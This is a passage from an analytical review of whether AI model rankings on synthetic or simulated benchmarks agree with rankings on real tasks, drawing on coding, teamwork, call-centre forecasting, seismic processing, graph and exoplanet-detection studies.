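Changing the style while keeping all the information made no difference on average for bug fixes. For new features, it lowered scores by 1.8 points on average, but not significantly for any model. Dropping the extras, the environment and the steps to reproduce the bug lowered bug-fix scores by 1.8 points in total. Dropping the desired behaviour as well lowered them by a further 8.0 points, a significant loss for all four models. For new features, leaving out the user's reason lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, though the loss was clear only for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

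The kind of information mattered more than the amount. Results were 3.8 to 6.1 points higher when requests stated the problem and the desired behaviour than when they stated the problem with extra details. Shortening the requests in a benchmark may therefore not make it realistic. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a coding benchmark with task descriptions a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, but whether they resemble what users write depends on which details they leave out.

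Leaving out the desired behaviour lowered all four models' scores by similar amounts, between 7.1 and 8.9 points, so their order changed little. Removing details that seemed unimportant on average changed the order more. DeepSeek V4 Flash led MiMo V2.5 Pro by 3.8 points when bug reports contained everything except the extras, but trailed it by 2.6 points when they contained only the problem and the desired behaviour. Flash may depend more on steps to reproduce a bug, but none of these removals caused a significant drop for either model. RealSWE therefore provides good evidence that sparse requests lower scores, but much weaker evidence that they change which model is best.

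Some of the lost points may also reflect unfair marking, because the tests stayed the same when the requests became vaguer. SWE-bench Pro comes with a list of requirements that its tests check, and Kim and colleagues merged this list into the problem statement before splitting the statement up. Removing the desired behaviour could therefore remove a detail that the tests check. An agent that made a different but sensible choice would then fail, while a real user might have accepted the result or asked for a correction. Autotrader's synthetic queries had a similar fault when they dropped words that the answer key relied on.

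The "original" reports are real, although the benchmark's designers selected them, while the "realistic" requests are synthetic queries that a model rewrote to resemble real ones. The comparison isolates the effect of wording but leaves out other features of live use, such as follow-up questions. Kim and colleagues did not test any of the strongest coding models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Stronger models may be better at working out what a user left unsaid, which could change the gaps between models.

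### Teamwork tasks from records and benchmarks

Rankings can agree very closely when the source of the tasks changes but the test setting stays the same. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 240 tasks in which an agent works in a small team and one teammate causes a problem, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut or failing to mention a crucial fact. The researchers built 94 tasks from real records, such as aviation accident reports and published clinical cases, and adapted the other 146 from existing benchmarks and datasets.

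The comparison covered 18 models, six of them at two levels of reasoning effort, for 24 model settings in total. Each setting was scored only on tasks it could solve alone. The rankings on the two groups of tasks had a tau of 0.93, so only about ten of the 276 pairs of settings changed order. Scores averaged 10.4 points lower on the benchmark-built tasks, so they carried over less well than the ranking.

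This is about as much agreement as anyone could expect. Rankings of the same 24 settings on the benchmark's public and held-out tasks, which both mix the two sources, agreed with a tau of 0.88. So changing the source of the tasks caused no more disagreement than drawing a new set, although the held-out set has only 80 tasks and is probably noisier than the public one. The order was also fairly easy to reproduce because overall scores varied widely, from 19 to 82.

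The main limitation is that both groups of tasks run in the same artificial setting. The difficult teammate follows a script of fixed lines, and language models choose the next line by labelling the agent's last message. The other teammates are language models. A real record supplies the facts of a case, but the researchers turned it into a conversation and decided what counts as success. The high tau shows that the source of these facts hardly affects the ranking, but it doesn't show that the ranking would hold in a real hospital or office. The difference between the sources is also less clear than it could be, because some of the benchmark-built tasks use real material, including GitHub issues and recorded negotiations between people.

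The type of teamwork mattered much more than the source. In the conflict tasks, a teammate demands a particular split of resources and threatens to leave, and the agent should hold out for the deal that is best for the whole team. Nemotron 3 Ultra came 17th of the 18 models overall but first on these tasks, with 53%. Claude Opus 5.5 came fourth overall but scored 8% on them. The scoring may account for part of this difference, since an agent earns half credit for refusing to give in even if it never reaches the best deal. Still, a company choosing an agent to negotiate for it should look at the results on these tasks and largely ignore the overall ranking.

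### Forecasts for simulated and real organisations

In *RehearsalBench*, Siddiqui and Perera compared a benchmark with events outside its test setting. The benchmark's questions come from a simulator of bank call centres. They fitted the simulator to one bank's records from the first half of 1999, using how often customers called, how long staff spent on each call, how long callers waited before hanging up and how often they called back. They checked it against the same bank's later records and those of a US bank, then varied the figures to create 14 fictional banks.

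Records from 1999 can't show how AI would affect a call centre, so the researchers partly assumed the effects of AI tools. For instance, the simulated voice agent handles 14% to 36% of calls without staff, a range based on a customer survey. The researchers found no published measurements for some other figures, such as the share of callers willing to use the voice agent, so they assumed a wide range for each.

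Every model forecasts the effects of the same changes at each bank, such as cutting two staff members or adding the voice agent. For each effect, it also gives a range that should contain the true value 80% of the time. The true effect is known because the simulator runs the same calls with and without each change.

The reference ranking comes from 33 real changes. Sixteen were at open-source software teams that adopted AI coding tools, nine at government contact centres, six in randomised workplace trials and two at the US bank. The benchmark ranking correlates with the reference ranking at a rho of 0.92 across 12 models. Because only a third of the changes involve contact centres, this is stronger evidence that the benchmark ranking carries over to real tasks than the same result from another set of call centres would be. The benchmark ranking put 89% of model pairs in the same order as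 the real changes did, compared with 67% when models were ranked by price. LMArena's general ranking matched the order for 60% of the pairs it covers.

The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, even apart from the wide interval of 0.50 to 0.92. A test of whether the models differed at all on the real changes gave a p-value of 0.07, so their true order is uncertain, and a rho as high as 0.92 against such a noisy ranking is probably partly luck. Rho falls to 0.73 without the two changes at the US bank, which are not fully independent of the benchmark because the researchers used that bank's records to check the simulator.

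The models might also have memorised the outcomes of some changes. In an early check, at least one model identified the source of 37 of the 38 candidate changes. Siddiqui and Perera disguised most of the cases more heavily and excluded 29 model-change pairs in which the model appeared to have memorised the result. When they also removed every change whose source a model had identified, rho was still 0.83, so memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the agreement.

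A high rank in *RehearsalBench* may partly reflect a model's ability to judge its own uncertainty. The scoring rewards narrow ranges that contain the right answer, and models whose ranges were reliable on the simulated banks tended to have reliable ranges on the real changes too (rho 0.78). This ability is useful for forecasting, but it differs from predicting the size of an effect accurately. All the models in the main evaluation overestimated how many repeat calls a voice agent would cause, by a factor of about five.

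The comparison also covers only forecasts, while many companies would want a model to recommend a change. *RehearsalBench* scores recommendations as well, and the models rank differently on them. GPT-6 Luna's forecasts were nearly as good as Claude Haiku 5.5's, but its plans reduced a bank's costs by only 0.7% on average, compared with at least 5% for Haiku's. Nobody has checked the ranking of recommendations against real organisations.

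### Real sales data and outside problems

The supply-chain study *Toward Sustainable AI Deployment* found identical model rankings on synthetic and real-data tasks. However, its 33 real-data tasks cover only demand forecasting, while the full benchmark also includes work such as planning delivery routes and judging suppliers. Operations-management experts wrote the tasks it calls synthetic, so the result can't show whether rankings on tasks written by a language model would carry over to real ones.

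Some of the agreement must also be luck, because Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout were only 0.007 apart on the full benchmark, and 33 tasks are far too few to separate them reliably.

Of the six models, only these two were also tested on IndustryOR, an outside set of 100 planning and resource-allocation problems that the study describes as real-world. Llama 3.3 had been slightly ahead on the supply-chain benchmark, but on IndustryOR it solved 25% of the problems and Scout solved 38%. The difference is about two standard errors, so it may well be real. A single pair of nearly tied models is weak evidence about whether rankings transfer in general, but the reversal shows that the study's perfect agreement may not extend beyond its own tasks.

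### Tests built from live coding sessions

A buyer of a coding agent mostly wants to know whether developers will keep its code and finish their work faster. Companies can measure this with an A/B test, which randomly assigns different models to different users. But few companies publish how the models ranked in these tests alongside a benchmark ranking. The tests are also slow. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that A/B tests at Meta take weeks to give a clear result.

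They instead turn past sessions into a benchmark called Harvest. Each task uses the exact words a Meta developer typed to a coding assistant. The researchers find the code change that followed, undo it in the current codebase, and ask a new agent to carry out the request. The agent succeeds if its code passes tests that fail without the original change. A language model filters out requests that tests can't check, such as questions about how code works.

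Harvest differs from SWE-bench in more than wording. Its most common programming language is Meta's Hack, whereas SWE-bench uses only Python. Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and new features are both more common in Harvest than bug fixes. The developers also refer to internal tools and earlier changes without explaining them. RealSWE holds all of these factors constant, so it can't show how they affect a ranking.

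Five models each solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of Harvest's 132 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro finished within about a point of each other, and Jha and colleagues treat them as tied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were clearly behind. The software around the model mattered more than the choice among the top three. Giving a basic agent files with notes about the codebase raised its score by 6.4 points, but the same files didn't help a more advanced agent.

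Harvest uses real requests, but only from sessions that had a single request and led to code that the developer merged. This excludes sessions in which the assistant failed and the developer gave up, as well as long conversations in which the developer had to correct the assistant. A better model might make the most difference in these cases. Passing the tests also doesn't guarantee that a developer would have accepted the new code.

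Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, has a similar benchmark called CursorBench. It uses vague requests from real sessions that involve several files. One task is just an error trace and the word "fix". Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, lists planning, code review and understanding a codebase among the benchmark's tasks. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional article about a customer, Cursor built the test after noticing that public benchmark scores no longer matched how developers received new models. Cursor has a great deal of usage data, so its account is relevant, but the article gives no figures to show how far the rankings had diverged.

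A model's rank on CursorBench can also depend on its reasoning effort. In version 4.1, Gemini 4 Hydrogen scores 57.3% at high effort, slightly ahead of Gemini 4 Argon's 56.5%, though Cursor warns that small differences between scores may not be meaningful. At low effort, Hydrogen scores 23.9% and Argon 47.9%. A team that chose Hydrogen for its high-effort score and then ran it at low effort to save money could end up with a much worse model.

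A company's own benchmark can be closer to its users' work and still be biased. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Cursor's Composer 2.5 came third on several independent coding benchmarks, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but beat both on CursorBench at default settings. Cursor trained Composer to work with its own agent software, so the model may be better for people who use that software. But Cursor also designed CursorBench, and a developer can easily end up training its model for the test it uses to measure progress.

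Results from real users could help settle which explanation is right. TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents* reports that Cursor also runs controlled experiments with its users to catch cases where benchmark scores and developers' satisfaction differ. If Composer beat the other two models in those experiments, its lead on CursorBench would be much more convincing. The public leaderboard lists scores, costs and the number of steps each agent took, but not how the same models did with users.

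## Results where a simulator produces the test data

Outsiders can rarely compare a coding benchmark with live use, but in some sciences it is easier to check whether rankings carry over. A simulator computes data from physical laws or a statistical recipe, and researchers can run the same methods on simulated data and on real data, which in this section means measured or recorded data. They can also compare two simulators against the same real data to see which better preserves the ranking of the methods. Unlike the search and coding studies, these tests don't use queries written by a language model, so a model's wording can't explain a reversal in the rankings.

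### Seismic processing

Companies that explore for oil and gas set off a small shock, such as a burst of compressed air at sea, and record the echoes at many receivers. Software has to clean each receiver's record, called a *trace*, before anyone can interpret it. *SPBENCH* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared neural networks for cleaning traces on both synthetic records, computed from the wave equation, and field records.

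Every network in the study was trained and tested separately in each setting. The results therefore compare network designs, and a network trained on synthetic records could do much worse if used directly on field records. Training the networks separately in each setting also rules out unequal preparation as a reason for the rankings to differ, as in Zhang and colleagues' study of equal fine-tuning.

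Scores are in decibels (dB), and a gain of 6 dB roughly halves the error.

| Task | Kendall's tau, synthetic and field | Change in scores on field data | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove random noise | 0.73 | 70% of methods lose more than 1 dB | Same |
| Fill in missing traces | 0.49 | All lose, by a median of 2.7 dB | Different |
| Remove ground roll (strong surface waves) | 0.38 | Mixed | Different |
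| Separate overlapping shots | 0.24 | All gain, by a median of 5.6 dB | Same |

On the last task, every method scores higher on field data than on synthetic data, and the two rankings agree less than on any other task. A network called SCRN still ranks first on both sets, so a buyer who chose the top method on synthetic data would also have picked the best one on field data.

Choosing a model by its synthetic ranking can increase error much more when the task is to fill in missing traces. For gaps of 20 neighbouring traces, CA-Unet, a network designed for such gaps, ranks first of 13 on synthetic data, 0.14 dB ahead of UNet-L. On field data, CA-Unet ranks 11th and UNet-L ranks first, 5.2 dB ahead of CA-Unet. Someone who chose CA-Unet for its synthetic ranking would therefore get an error on the field data about 1.8 times as large as with UNet-L.

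The four taus may differ because the damage to the synthetic and field records matches more closely in some tasks than in others. The taus are higher for random noise and missing traces, where Liu and colleagues damaged both sets of records in the same way. The ground roll is simulated in the synthetic set and real in the field set. For overlapping shots, they artificially combined real field records, but with a different timing pattern from the synthetic set.

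This explanation is plausible but far from established. Two unrelated rankings of ten methods would often have a tau of 0.25 or more in either direction, so the two lowest values could be due to chance. Agreement also varies within a task. For random noise, tau is 0.73 at the middle of three noise levels, but in the published scores it is 0.60 with weaker noise and 0.38 with stronger noise, even though the noise added to the simulated and field data is of the same kind and strength. Seven of the ten methods also show no variation between three training runs on the field data at the middle level, which is odd for neural networks trained from different random seeds. The real uncertainty may therefore be larger than reported.

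### How strong the simulated interference should be

The ground-roll task has five synthetic levels with steadily stronger simulated surface waves. Liu and colleagues compared only level 5 with the field data, but their published scores allow the same comparison at every level. The table covers the ten methods with results on both synthetic and field data. These methods averaged 18.1 dB on field data. The last column shows the regret from choosing the method that leads at each level.

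| Level | Average score, dB | Tau with field ranking | Regret on field data, dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.6 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 0.27 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 16.9 | 0.38 | 1.41 |
| 7 | 15.0 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| 9 | 13.4 | 0.64 | 0 |

Agreement with the field data rises with every level, probably because of network size. Three of the designs come in a standard and a larger version. At level 1, the standard version beats the larger one in all three cases. At level 9, the larger version wins every time, as it does on the field data. The strength of the interference therefore determines which version ranks higher.

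The field data look about as hard as levels 3 and 5, judging by average score. A designer who set the simulator's difficulty to match that average would have chosen a level with poor agreement and the highest regret.

The comparison uses the same ten methods at every level, and nobody chose level 9 before seeing the field results. Field crews cannot record the same ground without ground roll, so experts produced the reference answers by processing the records. A method may therefore score well in the field partly by imitating their processing.

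### Two generators for the same real data

*GraphUniverse* (Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of generating graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. The researchers measured a few properties of each real dataset, then made one synthetic version with their own generator, also called GraphUniverse, and another in the style of an earlier generator, GraphWorld.

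The two versions differ in several ways at once. The table shows the settings for a dataset of molecules tested against HIV, where a node's type is its chemical element.

| Feature | GraphUniverse version | GraphWorld version |
|---|---|---|
| Number of graphs | Many | One |
| Nodes per graph | 13 to 46 | 1,000 |
| Links per node | 2.00 to 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Share of links between nodes of the same type | 32% to 84% | 61% |
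| Types per graph | 2 to 5 | 3 |
| Test data | New graphs | Other nodes in the same graph |

GraphUniverse also keeps each node type consistent across graphs, so nodes of one type have similar features and tend to link to the same other types in every graph. What a model learns from one graph can therefore help it with another.

Model rankings on the GraphUniverse versions correlated positively with rankings on every real dataset. With GraphWorld, the correlation was negative for half of the real datasets. The paper lists five real datasets in its main text but six in its appendix. It reports the correlations only in charts.

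These results leave out DeepSet and GraphMLP, two simple baselines that don't pass information along links. Both did badly almost everywhere, so including them would have raised the correlations, especially for GraphWorld. With only seven models left, a single correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The real datasets aren't very independent of each other, because all but one consist of molecules.

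The comparison can't show which difference between the generators matters most. A separate experiment on generated data suggests that testing on new graphs is important. GIN did very well when training and testing used the same graph but poorly on new graphs, while Neural Sheaf Diffusion did the opposite. But the version with many graphs also varied their properties, so the results could be due to either the new graphs or the varied properties. Generating many graphs that all have the average properties would help separate these explanations.

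GraphUniverse's positive correlations are more surprising because its synthetic test leaves out so much. Models predicted each node's type on the synthetic graphs, whereas the real tasks included predicting properties of whole molecules. The generator also can't be set to produce specific small structures, such as rings or triangles, which chemical properties often depend on. If the positive correlations are reliable, these seven models can keep roughly the same order even when the synthetic test lacks a realistic task and realistic chemistry.

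### AI agents looking for planets

*STARGAZER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing the full question about synthetic queries and difficulty tiers. It gave AI agents measurements of a star's velocity over time. A planet's gravity makes its star wobble, so an agent can infer the number of planets and their orbits from these measurements. The benchmark has 100 simulated tasks and 20 based on published observations of real stars.

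Each simulated task gets a difficulty *d* from its construction:

*d* = planets + weak signal + resonance + short coverage + few observations + stellar noise

The total is limited to the range from 1 to 10. The points are as follows:

- *Planets*: one point each, up to four.
- *Weak signal*: none if the signal is more than five times the noise, and up to three if it is no larger than the noise.
- *Resonance*: up to two if planets' orbital periods are close to a simple ratio such as 2:1.
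- *Short coverage*: up to two if the observations span fewer than three orbits of the inner planet.
- *Few observations*: none for 80 or more, and up to three for fewer than 30.
- *Stellar noise*: up to three for correlated noise from the star itself.

One task gets 3 points for its three planets, 2 for its two resonances and 2 for its 43 observations. Those 7 points put it in the hard tier even before counting signal strength or coverage.

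An answer passes only if it fits the data closely, fits it better than a flat line does, has the right number of planets and describes their orbits accurately. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed across three runs.

| Model | Easy (1–2) | Medium (3–6) | Hard (7–10) | Real stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-codex | 80.0 | 30.8 | 4.2 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.7 | 33.6 | 2.5 | 0 |
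| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7 | 35.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.3 | 22.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 5.8 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 40.0 | 24.2 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.7 | 25.0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13.3 | 17.9 | 0.8 | 0 |

The model ranking changes a lot with difficulty. Kendall's tau, corrected for ties, is 0.47 between the easy and medium tiers and 0.30 between easy and hard. But the ranking on the hard tier is mostly noise, since the best model passed about seven of its 120 attempts and the worst passed none.

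The ranking on easy tasks partly reflects limits on time and computing. GPT-5.2 hit one of these limits in 60% of its attempts at easy tasks. When it submitted an answer to an easy task, it described the orbits accurately enough 86% of the time. A research group that allowed more time and computing might therefore rank it much higher.

All but one of the models did worse at each harder tier, and Liu and colleagues treat the general decline as support for their difficulty scale. The decline is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had adjusted the points after pilot runs so that pass rates would fall with difficulty.

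### Why the real stars can't rank the agents

No model passed any of the 20 real tasks, so there is no real-task ranking to compare with the simulated one, and Kendall's tau is undefined because every model is tied. Even a model with a true pass rate of 14% would have about a 5% chance of failing 20 independent tasks, so the test could easily miss differences smaller than this. Scores were much lower on the real tasks than in simulation, but this result doesn't show whether the models' order would carry over.

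The drop also suggests that the difficulty labels don't carry over to real stars. Four of the real stars have one known planet, a strong signal and more than 80 observations. Unless stellar noise adds points, the formula would probably give each of them a difficulty of 1. At its 80% pass rate on easy tasks, GPT-5.3-codex should have passed nine or ten of its twelve attempts at these four stars, but it passed none.

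The formula omits several features of real observations. The data for 51 Pegasi combine six instruments, each with its own zero point. In another case, the planet passes in front of its star and distorts some of the velocity measurements. Agents may find such data much harder than simulated data for a one-planet system with the same score.

A fault in the data conversion or marking is also possible. For the star HD 69830, three models from different companies found the correct orbital periods but reported nearly the same inflated wobble sizes, including about 8.3 metres per second for a planet with a published value of 3.5. Such similar errors suggest a shared cause, such as the converted data or a fitting method that all three could have used. Liu and colleagues report that standard astronomy software recovered the published values for every system, which makes a fault in the data less likely.

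Simulating the same four stars, with their published planets and actual observation times, would help separate these explanations. If agents passed the simulated copies, the cause would have to be something the simulator leaves out or a fault in the real tasks. The researchers could also get a reference ranking by giving partial credit, for example for the correct number of planets or accurate periods. Stronger models may pass some of the real tasks, which would at least distinguish them from the others.

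### Finding the features that matter

Even before real results are available, changing one simulated feature at a time and checking whether the ranking changes can help show which features a simulator must reproduce to preserve the ranking. In Liu and colleagues' seismic tests, switching the simulated noise from Gaussian to Poisson left the ranking of the ten shared methods unchanged at two of three noise levels. At the third, only methods within about 0.1 dB of each other changed places. The strength of the ground roll mattered much more, as the rankings at its weakest and strongest levels had a tau of only 0.42. A designer with limited time should therefore focus on measuring the strength of real ground roll rather than on matching the exact type of random noise.

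This method can miss features that the designer never varies. For overlapping shots, the model ranking barely changed as the overlap got stronger (tau 0.87), yet it agreed poorly with the ranking on field data. The cause may be the timing of the shots or the underlying records, since both differ between the two sets. Testing synthetic records with the field timing, and field records with the synthetic timing, could help tell which. The designer could fix a timing problem by changing how the simulator schedules the shots, but a problem with the records would require more realistic simulated ground, which is much harder.
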